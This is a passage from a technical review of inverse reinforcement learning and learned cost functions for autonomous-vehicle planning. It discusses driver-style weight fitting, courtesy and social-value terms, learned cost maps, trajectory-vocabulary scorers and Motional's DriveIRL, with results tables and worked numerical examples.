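The fitted weights also depend on the planning horizon. As in the earlier example of overtaking a lorry, a shorter horizon requires a larger weight on delay to explain the same manoeuvre. Huang and colleagues use candidate trajectories that last five seconds, and Ozkan and colleagues fit trajectories over one second, so their speed weights would not be comparable even for the same driver.

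Who was driving also matters. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) fitted a cost to city driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's automated cars collected with their own sensors. For each situation, the model generates 10 to 30 candidate trajectories and uses a neural network to predict how other road users would react to each one. The cost covers speed, comfort, headway, sideways distance and predicted collisions.

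In 2,246 test situations, the closest of the three most probable candidate trajectories ended an average of 2.78 metres from the recorded position after five seconds. A neural network trained to score the same candidates was almost as accurate, at 2.91 metres. The learned weights also matched the recordings better than weights an expert had tuned by hand. But Huang and colleagues fitted the weights to recordings of the Waymo car itself, which they chose because they contained no aggressive or unsafe driving. Wherever software was in control, the weights reflect Waymo's planner rather than a human driver.

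### Individual weights and shared weights

In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) fitted separate weights to each person's motorway driving so that an automated car could reproduce that person's style. At each step of the fitting, their method finds the single best trajectory under the current weights and compares its features with the driver's. Doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged, so the method can recover how a person balances speed and comfort, but not how consistently they do so.

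It is also slow, because it has to solve a planning problem at every step. When Wu and colleagues tried it on free driving through a roundabout, fitting took 30 hours, compared with six minutes for their sampling method. Its average error was also larger, at 0.29 metres compared with 0.21.

To measure how much individual weights help, Huang and colleagues picked 100 vehicles from the US-101 recordings, half of which changed lanes. They cut each vehicle's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 clips of five seconds, fitted that vehicle's weights on 35 clips and tested them on the other 15. For comparison, they fitted one shared set of weights to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. The error is the distance between the driver's final position and the end of the closest of the model's three most probable trajectories:

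| Model | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Individual weights | 2.07 m |
| Shared weights | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change formulas | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The last two models produce only one trajectory each, so the learned costs had an advantage in producing three. The comparison between individual and shared weights is fairer in that respect, and the difference of 0.61 metres between them was statistically significant.

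However, fifty clips of five seconds must overlap to fit into a minute. A new clip starts roughly every 1.1 seconds, so almost every test clip shares several seconds with clips in the training set. Each vehicle's own fit had already used most of the driving in its test, often in the same lane behind the same car. The shared fit didn't have this advantage for most of the vehicles.

The accuracy of individual weights also depended more on knowing exactly what the surrounding traffic would do. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded movements of nearby vehicles with predictions, the error rose to 2.32 metres for individual weights and 2.72 metres for shared ones, narrowing the gap to 0.41 metres. A more convincing test of personal style would be to fit weights to one trip and use them to predict the same person's driving on another day.

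One person's driving can vary a lot within the same task. Ozkan and colleagues had one driver follow a simulated car through nine speed patterns, 30 times each, and the driver's speed and acceleration differed noticeably between repetitions. They therefore fitted a separate set of weights to each three-second segment, then fitted a distribution over all the sets. If a driver's weights vary from one segment to the next, two drivers recorded for a minute each may appear to have different styles only because of what happened during their recordings.

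Their headway feature also makes the weights difficult to interpret as preferences. It penalises departures from a desired gap, which they calculate from the driver's own average headway in that stretch of driving. A tailgater and a cautious driver can therefore have the same weight, because it measures how closely each driver keeps to their desired gap, not the size of that gap.

### Finding styles in a mixed crowd

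When a dataset contains many unlabelled drivers, an analyst can look for a few common styles instead of fitting each one separately. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, using 270 drives through a roundabout in Germany and another in the United States. They chose drives with little interaction and used three features: acceleration, jerk and departure from a comfortable speed for the bend.

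One version of the method sorts the drives into three groups with similar feature values and fits a cost to each group. The other fits a separate cost to each drive. To predict what a new driver will do next, it finds the recorded drives most similar to the driver's recent behaviour and averages their costs, giving closer matches more weight.

| Method | Average error on 60 test drives |
|---|---|
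| One cost for everybody | 9.91 m |
| Three groups | 8.67 m |
| Average of the 19 most similar drives | 6.46 m |

On simulated drives without measurement noise, using only the most similar drive worked best. On real drives, averaging over more of the similar drives reduced the error, which Sun and colleagues attribute to noise and sparse data. Weights fitted to one real drive were therefore an unreliable guide even to a similar drive, and it would be rash to treat them as that driver's values.

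Sun and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the three styles. Ten students with a technical background in automated driving watched 60 videos of drives generated from the group costs, along with speed profiles. They judged whether each driver was keeping to a desired speed, minimising acceleration or showing no preference, and their answers largely agreed with the fitted styles. In a second study, the same students compared simulated drives with the real ones, and more often chose those from the new methods as the better imitation.

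The groups were based on speed, acceleration and jerk, which the students could also see. The students' agreement shows that the styles are recognisable, but not why anyone drove that way. A driver may go round a roundabout gently for comfort, to save fuel or because they aren't sure which exit to take.

### Deciding whether to yield

Some differences between drivers come from a decision rather than a style. When two cars approach a merge, either can go first, but a trajectory halfway between yielding and passing might cause a crash. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model the decision and the motion separately:

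$$P(\tau) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

Here $d$ is a decision, such as to yield or to pass, and $\tau$ is the trajectory that carries it out. Each decision has its own cost function for trajectories. The probability of a decision depends on the cost of its best trajectory and on an angle that describes which way one car moves around the other. If the best trajectory has a cost of 3 for yielding and 4 for passing, and the angle makes no difference, a weight of one on cost gives a 73% chance of yielding.

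They took 134 merges from the Interstate 80 recordings, fitted the model to 80 and tested it on 54. For the test, they cut the drives into 2,000 short pieces and gave each model four possible manoeuvres, one of which had really happened. The score squares the error in each predicted probability, with extra penalties that depend on the kind of mistake. Lower is better:

| Part of the score | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical IRL |
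|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the manoeuvre that happened | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive manoeuvres | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Failure to anticipate dangerous manoeuvres | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

Hierarchical IRL had the best total but the worst score on the manoeuvre the driver actually made. Its error of 0.112 there equals that of a model that always gives the true manoeuvre a probability of 67%, while the neural network's error corresponds to 76%. Whether the method is better depends on how much the user cares about the other two kinds of mistake. When the model was given the driver's decision, its predicted trajectories were on average 0.62 metres from the real ones over three seconds, though that figure comes from only 20 drives.

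The model also receives the other car's future trajectory. This makes sense in use, where the other car is automated and its plan is available. But in the recordings the other driver was a human reacting to the merge, so if that driver slows down, the slowing is a clue that the merging car went first.

Separating the decision from the motion can also mix up goals and preferences. The model assigns a target position behind the other car if the driver has decided to yield, or ahead of it if they have decided to pass. The gap they leave then depends on both where the analyst puts the target and how much the driver values safety.

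### A cost for inconveniencing others

Drivers often leave enough room when they merge that the person behind doesn't need to brake. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, represent this with an extra term in the cost:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\max\{0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

$C_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost given what the first driver does, and $C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}$ is the other driver's cost in some alternative situation. If cutting in raises the other driver's cost from 2 to 5, the courtesy term adds $3\lambda$. If the first driver's action lowers it from 2 to 1, the term adds nothing. This asymmetry comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

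Whether a car's behavior is courteous depends on the alternative it is compared with. Sun and colleagues simulated a human turning right while an automated car approached from the left. If the alternative is a road without the automated car, or one where it does its best to help, the courteous car slows down and lets the human go first. If the alternative is that the car keeps its speed, the courteous car goes first, because the human would have had to wait anyway.

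"Courteous Autonomous Cars" (Sun et al., 2018) tested whether human drivers are courteous by fitting a cost function with and without a courtesy term, which penalizes inconvenience to another driver. It fitted both versions to 100 left lane changes on Interstate 80, then used them to plan trajectories for another 53. As the paper acknowledges, an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so the 53 unseen lane changes are a better test. The trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind.

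The courtesy study shows the size of the improvement only in a plot. The closest numerical evidence is from Huang and colleagues, whose cost includes a braking feature $b$ that also measures inconvenience to other drivers. Removing $b$ raised the error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with individual weights, and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with shared weights.

Adding courtesy drastically changed the other weights, shown here relative to the weight on reaching the target lane:

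| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other vehicles | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The speed weight was 36 times the jerk weight before the list of features changed and about 1/340 of it afterwards. The features have different units, so neither ratio alone measures how much drivers care about speed compared with comfort. But both fits used the same units and the same 100 lane changes, so the new list of features alone changed the apparent trade-off between speed and jerk by a factor of about 12,000.

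### Courtesy or self-protection?

Better prediction doesn't explain why drivers leave room. The warning from Tran and colleagues' 2026 review about toll roads also applies to merging, because several causes can produce the same behaviour.

Even a completely selfish driver would want to avoid pulling out close in front of a faster car, for fear of a crash. Suppose a driver pulls out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 28 m/s. If the driver is also doing 28 m/s, the gap stays the same. If the driver is doing only 20 m/s, the car behind will hit them in 1.9 seconds unless it brakes or swerves.

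The selfish cost in the courtesy study cannot represent the fear of being hit from behind. Its only safety feature sums $e^{-d}$ over nearby vehicles, where $d$ is the distance to each, so the car behind adds the same amount in both merges, and at 15 metres that amount is practically zero. The courtesy term differs between the merges because the car behind has to brake in only one of them. Drivers who cared only about not being hit from behind could therefore appear courteous.

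Huang and colleagues' cost is a somewhat better test, because it already includes headway to the car behind and the braking feature still improved its predictions. But this headway is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, so it is the same 0.54 seconds in both merges. To test courtesy against self-protection properly, researchers would need to first add the time to collision with the car behind to the selfish cost, then check whether courtesy still improves the predictions.

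Drivers' goals could have a similar effect. The selfish cost gives every driver the same incentive to reach the target lane, but a driver whose lane is about to end cannot wait for a large gap the way a driver moving left only to go a little faster can. If most of the recorded drivers were in no hurry to change lanes, their patience could show up as courtesy in the fitted weights.

Some of the improvement may also come from smoother planning. The weight on jerk was more than 100 times larger in the courteous cost, and Sun and colleagues describe a merge that was much smoother and less aggressive under that cost. Giving the selfish planner the same jerk weight would show how much of the gain remains.

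The most useful evidence would come from situations where a driver can inconvenience others without endangering anyone. For instance, a driver who overtakes very slowly may hold up a line of cars that are all following at a safe distance. Speeding up briefly or pulling in early helps the people behind but does little for the driver's own safety. Researchers could also use a simulator to vary how much a manoeuvre delays someone else while keeping the crash risk constant.

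Designers of an automated car may not need to determine the motive. Sun and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ higher than in human driving, particularly when the car has no passengers, and warn that a good model of human drivers may not be what a car should optimise.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how people weigh their own rewards against those of others. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) applied it to automated driving in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*. It represents the balance as an angle $\alpha$:

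$$R = \cos(\alpha)\,R_{\text{self}} + \sin(\alpha)\,R_{\text{others}}.$$

At 0° a driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° they weight their own and others' rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about others' rewards. Unlike the courtesy term, this formula also rewards making other people better off than they would have been.

Zhou and colleagues use Bayesian IRL to estimate each driver's angle from three seconds of motion. They then pass the estimate to a diffusion model, a neural network that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise, to predict the next five seconds. The closest predictions came within 0.28 metres of the real trajectory on average in NGSIM and 0.24 metres in highD, compared with 0.35 and 0.31 for the best earlier model they tested. To see what the estimated angle added, they also tried giving every driver the same angle:

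| Angle | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Estimating each driver's angle reduced the error by three or four centimetres compared with assuming 45° for everyone. The model with the fixed angle already beat the best earlier model, so roughly half of the improvement came from other parts of the system. One of these is the automated car's planned trajectory, which in these recordings was another human's future driving, as in the hierarchical model.

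The angle is also hard to interpret as a measure of altruism. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reward for others should include safe headways, so a driver who keeps their distance for fear of a crash would look more altruistic.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a merge on Interstate 80, where a car travelling at 16 m/s moves into the lane of a car travelling at about 7 m/s. While the faster car brakes and merges, the slower car stays slow, and its estimated angle rises from near 0° to about 135°. They interpret this as strong altruism, because the slow car is leaving space. But the cosine of 135° is negative, so the formula implies that the driver wants to be worse off. It seems much more likely that the driver was stuck in slow traffic. After the merge, the slow car speeds up and its angle falls to about 22°, even though the method assumes that a driver's orientation stays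 the same during a short interaction.

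## Cost maps learned from sensor data and driving logs

The fits to lane changes and merges started from a short list of features and the position of every vehicle. A car on the road has only its sensor data, which may include a kerb, a bollard or a patch of grass that the features don't cover. Cost maps replace the feature list with a neural network, which takes in laser scans, and often a road map, as a grid seen from above and outputs a cost for each cell. A planner then adds up the costs of the cells under each candidate trajectory and picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

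Suppose a van is parked ahead. The path straight ahead crosses cells with costs of 1, 9 and 1, for a total of 11. The path around the van crosses cells with costs of 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5, so the car goes around.

Researchers learned costs of this kind before they used deep networks to do it. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) used expert examples to learn planning costs for Crusher, an off-road vehicle.

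### Laser scans from Milton Keynes

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) passed the maximum-entropy gradient back through a network that outputs a grid of costs at once, and tested the method on toy problems. *Watch This* (2016) applied it to raw sensor data from urban driving.

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, learned cost maps from 25,000 demonstrations by 13 drivers in the centre of Milton Keynes and compared them with a hand-made map. The hand-made map treated a cell as an obstacle if its laser points spanned too wide a range of heights. This rule can wrongly mark a slope as an obstacle. It can do the same to an underpass, because the laser hits both floor and ceiling. It can also mark stairs as drivable.

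They trained one network from scratch. They first trained another to copy the hand-made map, then refined it on the demonstrations. Lower is better in both columns:

| Cost map | Negative log likelihood of human paths | Distance from human paths |
|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Learned from scratch | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Copied from the hand-made map, then refined | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the learned maps had an advantage on likelihood, because training maximises it directly. Both measures also depend on the overall scale of the costs, so a hand-made map with sensible relative costs but the wrong scale would score badly.

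A second test measured how well each map distinguished real, drivable trajectories from artificial ones that hit something. The hand-made map rarely accepted a colliding trajectory but rejected many drivable ones. The refined network accepted far more of the drivable trajectories and was almost as good at rejecting collisions.

All the learned maps showed false obstacles starting about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrations. During training, the planner's paths sometimes went further than that but the human paths never did, so the gradient raised the cost of everything beyond that distance.

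Cells that neither the drivers nor the planner visit get no training signal, so their costs depend on how the network generalises. First training the network to copy the hand-made map gives every cell a target. A later journal article, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, refines a hand-made map in the same way to handle stairs, slopes and underpasses.

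### The Neural Motion Planner

The Milton Keynes maps had one cost for each place, which isn't enough in moving traffic, where a gap that is free now may be full in two seconds. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) made the cost depend on time as well as place. Their planner came from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and first appeared at a conference in 2019.

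The network takes in ten consecutive sweeps from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a detailed map of lanes, lane boundaries, traffic lights and stop signs. The grid covers 70 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side, in cells 20 centimetres wide. One branch of the network detects other vehicles and predicts their movements. The other produces a cost volume, which is a stack of seven cost maps half a second apart. If $c_t(x)$ is the cost of being at position $x$ at time $t$, a trajectory's cost is

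$$C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t(x_t).$$

The stack contains nearly two million costs, and the lowest-cost path that a real car could follow is too hard to compute exactly, so the planner samples trajectories, each with a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². Half follow straight lines, a quarter follow circular arcs, and a quarter follow clothoids, the curves a car traces when the driver turns the wheel at a steady rate.

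Nobody knows the correct cost of a cell, so the training has to rely on comparisons. Zeng and colleagues used the approach of max-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006. The human trajectory must cost less than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how bad the alternative is. With $\hat{x}_t$ for the human's position and $x^i_t$ for the position in alternative $i$, the loss for one recording is

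$$L = \max_i \sum_t \big[c_t(\hat{x}_t) - c_t(x^i_t) + d^i_t + \gamma^i_t\big]_+.$$

Here $d^i_t$ is the distance between the two positions, and $\gamma^i_t$ is a fixed penalty whenever the alternative breaks a rule, for example by running a red light or hitting a vehicle. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative values into zero.

Suppose a driver stops at a red light, and the planner considers two moments. The human trajectory currently costs 1 at the first and 2 at the second. One alternative stops slightly short of the human's position, and another runs the light, with a penalty of 10:

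| Alternative | Costs | Distances (m) | Penalties | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops short | 3, 2.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Runs the light | 2, 9 | 1, 6 | 0, 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

Running the light already costs 11 in total, compared with 3 for the human trajectory, but the loss requires a gap of 16 at the second moment alone. The maximum selects this alternative, so training raises the cost of the cell beyond the light and lowers the cost of the cell where the driver stopped. Once the gap is wide enough, stopping short becomes the worst case. It costs 2.5 more than the human trajectory, which exceeds the total margin of 1.5 it needs, but it still has a loss of 0.5 because a surplus at one moment cannot offset a shortfall at another. Zeng and colleagues designed the loss this way so that no single moment would dominate it.

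They trained the planner on 5,000 recorded scenarios from several North American cities and tested it on another 1,000. The results three seconds ahead were:

| Planner | Distance from human (m) | Collisions | Touches a solid yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the car's past motion | 2.03 | 1.81% | 6.73% |
| Imitation learning | 1.92 | 1.72% | 5.38% |
| Follows the lane and the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39% | 0.64% |
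| Hand-made cost map | 2.99 | 2.21% | 5.02% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 2.35 | 0.78% | 2.99% |

The planner collided less than half as often as imitation learning, although its trajectories were further from the human ones. The test was open-loop, so a "collision" means the plan overlapped with the recorded movement of another vehicle.

The hand-made cost map was also a weak baseline. It assigned a cost of 0 to the roads ahead, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everything else. Any trajectory that stayed on the road and hit nothing had a cost of zero, so the map did not favor driving in the middle of a lane or at a sensible speed.

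When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty for breaking rules, the collision rate rose from 0.78% to 1.40%. That penalty, which engineers had written into the loss, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the planner's advantage over imitation learning. The demonstrations and the distance term accounted for at most the remaining third.

### Reading a cost map

Zeng and colleagues describe the cost volume as interpretable, and it does show where the planner assigns low cost. It is much harder to infer from it what drivers care about. If the lowest-cost strip in a lane runs half a metre left of the centre, drivers there may be keeping clear of the doors of parked cars, avoiding a sunken drain cover, or preparing for the next bend. The strip would look the same in each case.

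Cost values can't be compared between time steps. Adding 50 to every cell in the layer for one time step adds 50 to the cost of every trajectory, so it changes neither the planner's choice nor the loss. Zeng and colleagues keep the costs between −1,000 and 1,000 partly to stop them from drifting this way.

Within a layer, the margin also affects how large the differences are. Suppose 60% of drivers pass a traffic island on the left and 40% on the right, and nothing in the sensor data separates the two groups. If the paths differ at only one moment, when they are 3.5 metres apart, and passing on the left costs $D$ less, the average loss is

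$$0.6\,[3.5 - D]_+ + 0.4\,[3.5 + D]_+.$$

This is lowest at $D = 3.5$, and still is with a split of 95% to 5%. A maximum-entropy model would give a difference of 0.4 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. So a max-margin map can rank the two paths correctly, but the gap between their costs equals the distance between the paths and doesn't show how strongly drivers prefer one.

A cost volume also cannot represent some preferences, however much data it learns from. One example is a driver who doesn't mind which of two free lanes they are in but dislikes changing lanes. Suppose the planner looks at the car's position after one second and after three. Staying in the left lane uses the left cell both times, and staying in the right lane uses the right cell both times. Changing from left to right uses the left cell and then the right, and changing from right to left uses the other two cells.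 Together, the two lane changes use the same four cells as the two steady trajectories, so they have the same combined cost. If each steady trajectory costs 4, the lane changes cost 8 between them, and at least one must cost no more than staying in lane.

The same problem applies to jerk and any other feature that depends on several positions at once. Zeng and colleagues' sampler partly hides the problem, because a single curve with constant acceleration cannot weave from side to side. However, the smooth driving then comes from the engineers' choice of candidate trajectories rather than from the learned cost.

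### Named costs over predicted occupancy

The same group's next planner, P3, replaced the free-form map. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict occupancy, the probability that something will be in each cell at each moment, up to five seconds ahead. The network makes separate predictions for pedestrians, cyclists, several kinds of vehicle (such as parked and oncoming ones) and road users hidden from view. The planner combines these predictions with named costs for lane boundaries, traffic lights, progress, acceleration and jerk, and learns the weights with a max-margin loss. It computes jerk from the whole trajectory, so it can penalize jolts.

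The safety cost is a sum over time steps and classes $c$ of road user:

$$\sum_t \sum_c \big[w_c\, o_c(t, 0) + w_{cv}\, o_c(t, \lambda)\, v_t\big],$$

where $o_c(t, \lambda)$ is the highest predicted occupancy under the car's outline, widened by a safety margin $\lambda$, and $v_t$ is the car's speed. The second term is there to penalise driving fast near places that may be occupied.

Multiplying occupancy by speed removes the penalty for slowing down. Suppose a car passes a 15-metre stretch with a constant 0.1 chance that somebody is within the safety margin. With half-second steps, the pass takes six steps at 5 m/s and two at 15 m/s. Adding up occupancy alone gives 0.6 for the slow pass and 0.2 for the fast one, so slowing down would look three times worse. Multiplying by speed gives 3 for both. The slower plan therefore gets a lower total only if it covers less of the risky stretch within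 five seconds.

In an open-loop test, 1.78% of P3's plans led to a collision within five seconds, compared with 5.22% for the Neural Motion Planner. P3's plans were also closer to what the human drivers did, at 3.34 metres compared with 5.61, and had less than a third of the jerk. These gains can't all be credited to named costs, because Sadat and colleagues also credit smoother predictions over time and checking the whole area under the car. The earlier planner checked only the cell at the car's centre.

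Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), in *MP3*, extended the approach to driving without a detailed map. Their network predicts the drivable area, the lanes and the route from lidar data and a command such as "turn left". They also ran a much harder test, in which planners drove through 164 difficult simulated scenarios of 18 seconds each. A run succeeded if the car hit nothing, followed the route, and stayed on the road and out of oncoming traffic:

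| Planner | Succeeded | Left the route | Metres driven per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Motion Planner | 22.6% | 64.0% | 332 |
| Neural Motion Planner with commands | 21.3% | 47.6% | 159 |
| MP3 | 74.4% | 14.6% | 1,037 |

In Casas and colleagues' open-loop test, the Neural Motion Planner left the route in only 1.6% of plans. The closed-loop scenarios were harder, which explains some of the difference, but errors also had 18 seconds to build up. Many of the failures were navigation errors, as the original planner received no command in this test and so often had no information about where to turn.

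The weights in MP3 are also easier to interpret than those in P3. P3 trains everything together, so the planning loss can change the occupancy predictions as well as the weights. Halving a weight and doubling the predicted occupancy gives the same cost, and only a separate prediction loss keeps the predictions close to the actual occupancy. MP3 trains its predictions first, freezes them, and then fits the weights. Its weights can therefore be compared with the predictions held fixed, though the earlier problems of correlated and missing features remain.

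### Baidu's automatic tuning

Before the Uber work, Baidu was already learning the trade-offs in a planner with named features. Fan, Xia and colleagues wanted to replace the slow cycle of adjusting weights by hand, running simulations and returning to the road (*An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Their method compares each human trajectory with random ones from the same situation, and assumes that the human's should usually rank near the top. Training was practical on more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and 2.8 billion sampled trajectories because the method avoids solving the forward problem at every step.

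Comparing a human's trajectory with candidates from the same situation matters because driving conditions vary so much. If training compared a human crawling through a queue at 3 m/s with random trajectories from an empty motorway, the learned cost function might favour low speeds. Inside the queue, every candidate is slow, so the human's low speed doesn't look like a preference.

The network takes 21 inputs, including speed, jerk, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance to a stop line. It passes them through a hidden layer of 15 nodes and learns how much weight to give each future moment. Fan and colleagues tested it on choosing speeds along a given path in more than 3,400 simulated cases. They compared it with a network trained to distinguish human trajectories from random ones without pairing them by situation. Neither caused any collisions, but the paired version kept forward jerk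 within limits 97.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the unpaired one.

This is good evidence for comparing trajectories within a situation. The comparison was between two learned versions, so it doesn't show whether the tuned costs were better than the engineers' own. Baidu also drove the tuned planner on public roads.

### Scoring a fixed vocabulary of trajectories

Many recent end-to-end planners, which use one network to go from sensor data to a trajectory, have dropped the cost map and score each candidate trajectory directly. Because they can score the whole trajectory at once, they avoid the problem with lane changes.

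Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, sorted 700,000 recorded trajectories into 8,192 clusters and used the cluster centres as a fixed vocabulary. Each one lasts four seconds. The network learns from two sources:

1. **Human logs.** One output learns to give high probability to vocabulary trajectories close to the one the human drove.
2. **Rules.** A program runs every vocabulary trajectory through every training scene, using the true positions of other road users, and scores it for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Further outputs learn to predict these scores from sensor data.

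At selection, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest value of

$$-\big[w_1\log S_{\text{human}} + w_2\log S_{\text{collision}} + w_3\log S_{\text{area}} + w_4\log(5S_{\text{TTC}} + 2S_{\text{comfort}} + 5S_{\text{progress}})\big],$$

where every $S$ is a predicted score and TTC is time to collision. Li and colleagues searched for the best weights and found $w_1$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and $w_4$ between 1 and 10. Take $w_1 = 0.05$ and $w_4 = 5$. A trajectory that the network considers 100 times less likely for a human then loses $0.05 \times \log 100 = 0.23$. Raising the last bracket by 5% gains $5 \times \log 1.05 = 0.24$. So if the other scores are equal, a very small improvement under the rules outweighs a very large departure from human driving.

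On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, a scorer trained only on human logs got 80.9 out of 100. Adding the rule-based outputs raised this to 83.0, and adjusting the selection weights and the progress target raised it to 86.5. But the benchmark grades planners with the same rules that the network learned to predict, and its designers chose the weights in its formula: 5 for time to collision, 2 for comfort and 5 for progress. A high score therefore shows that the network can apply those rules from sensor data, but is only weak evidence that the network has learned what drivers want.

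*SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made the vocabulary 32 times larger, with 262,144 trajectories built by combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles. The planner first scores paths and speeds separately to narrow these to 400 trajectories, which the network then scores in detail. It scored 92.0 points on NAVSIM. The planner still learns from both human logs and rules, but it chooses its final trajectory using the benchmark's own weights.

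In closed-loop simulation on a different benchmark, Bench2Drive, it completed 70% of routes successfully, but its comfort score was only 18, compared with 49 for the much less successful SparseDrive. On NAVSIM, every planner in the comparison had a comfort score of at least 99.8 out of 100, so training on that measure does almost nothing to make a network drive more smoothly. The two benchmarks use different simulators, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they show how a cost learned from rules can miss whatever the rules measure poorly.

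Other planners depend on human choices to different degrees. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) does not use human demonstrations as training targets, but its trajectory vocabulary still contains natural driving patterns. *DriveZero* (2026) learns trajectories from another driving policy and predicts six rule-based scores. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) keeps an imitation output in addition to its rule-based outputs, and adds three trajectories of its own to the usual 8,192.

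Rules are useful partly because a recording shows only what the driver did, not which other options were reasonable, and the max-margin loss treats all of those options as worse. Three papers use rules to judge the alternatives instead. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses rule-based scores to pick several good trajectories from the vocabulary for each scene, and trains on those. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) bend the recorded trajectory into alternatives and score each in simulation. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) creates alternatives by shifting the recorded trajectory sideways and along the road in graded steps.

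*Improving While Deployed* (2026) gets some of those verdicts from takeovers, in which a human took control from the automated system. It trains a scorer on them and compares it with selection by fixed rules. A takeover is more informative than an ordinary recording because it includes both what the car was doing and what the human did instead. But people take over only when something seems wrong enough to act on, so takeovers provide little information about how to choose between two acceptable ways to drive.

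## Public-road tests of learned trajectory scoring

Takeovers can also measure how well a planner drives. Motional, a company that develops automated taxis, used them to compare four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. Three of the planners chose their trajectories with a scorer trained by maximum-entropy IRL, and the fourth used a hand-written cost. The comparison gives some idea of what a learned cost adds to a planner that engineers have already made reasonably safe.

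### Propose, filter and score

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, Motional's first planner of this kind. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the planned route. Each has a constant acceleration, from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to 1.5 m/s², and curves back to the centre of the lane if the car has drifted. A safety filter then removes the trajectories that could end in a crash, and a neural network scores the rest. The car starts to follow the highest-scoring trajectory, and the process repeats.

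The filter tests each candidate trajectory against a scenario in which the car follows it for one second and then gradually builds up to braking at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the gap never falls below 1.5 metres.

Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the vehicle ahead stops in 14.3 metres. If the car holds its speed for the first second, it needs 33.5 metres to stop, so the filter accepts that trajectory only when the gap is at least 20.7 metres. If the car instead begins by braking at 2 m/s², it stops in 21.9 metres and a gap of 9.1 metres is enough.

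In about 6% of the recordings that Phan-Minh and colleagues used, the human driver came within 1.7 seconds of the vehicle ahead. At 10 m/s that is 17 metres, a gap at which the filter would rule out holding speed. The filter can therefore reject trajectories that the scorer has correctly learned drivers prefer.

### How DriveIRL learned its scores

The scorer uses six features:

- time to collision with other road users
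- the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead
- the highest jerk
- the highest sideways acceleration
- how smoothly the trajectory continues the car's past motion
- how closely it keeps to the speed limit

The network turns each feature into a score between −1 and 1 and adds up the scores using learned weights. Each score also depends on the other features, so the same amount of jerk can affect the total differently from one trajectory to another. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed this interaction between features, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.018.

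The probability $P$ of each candidate is a softmax of its total score, and training minimises

$$-\big(1-P(\tau^*)\big)^2\log P(\tau^*),$$

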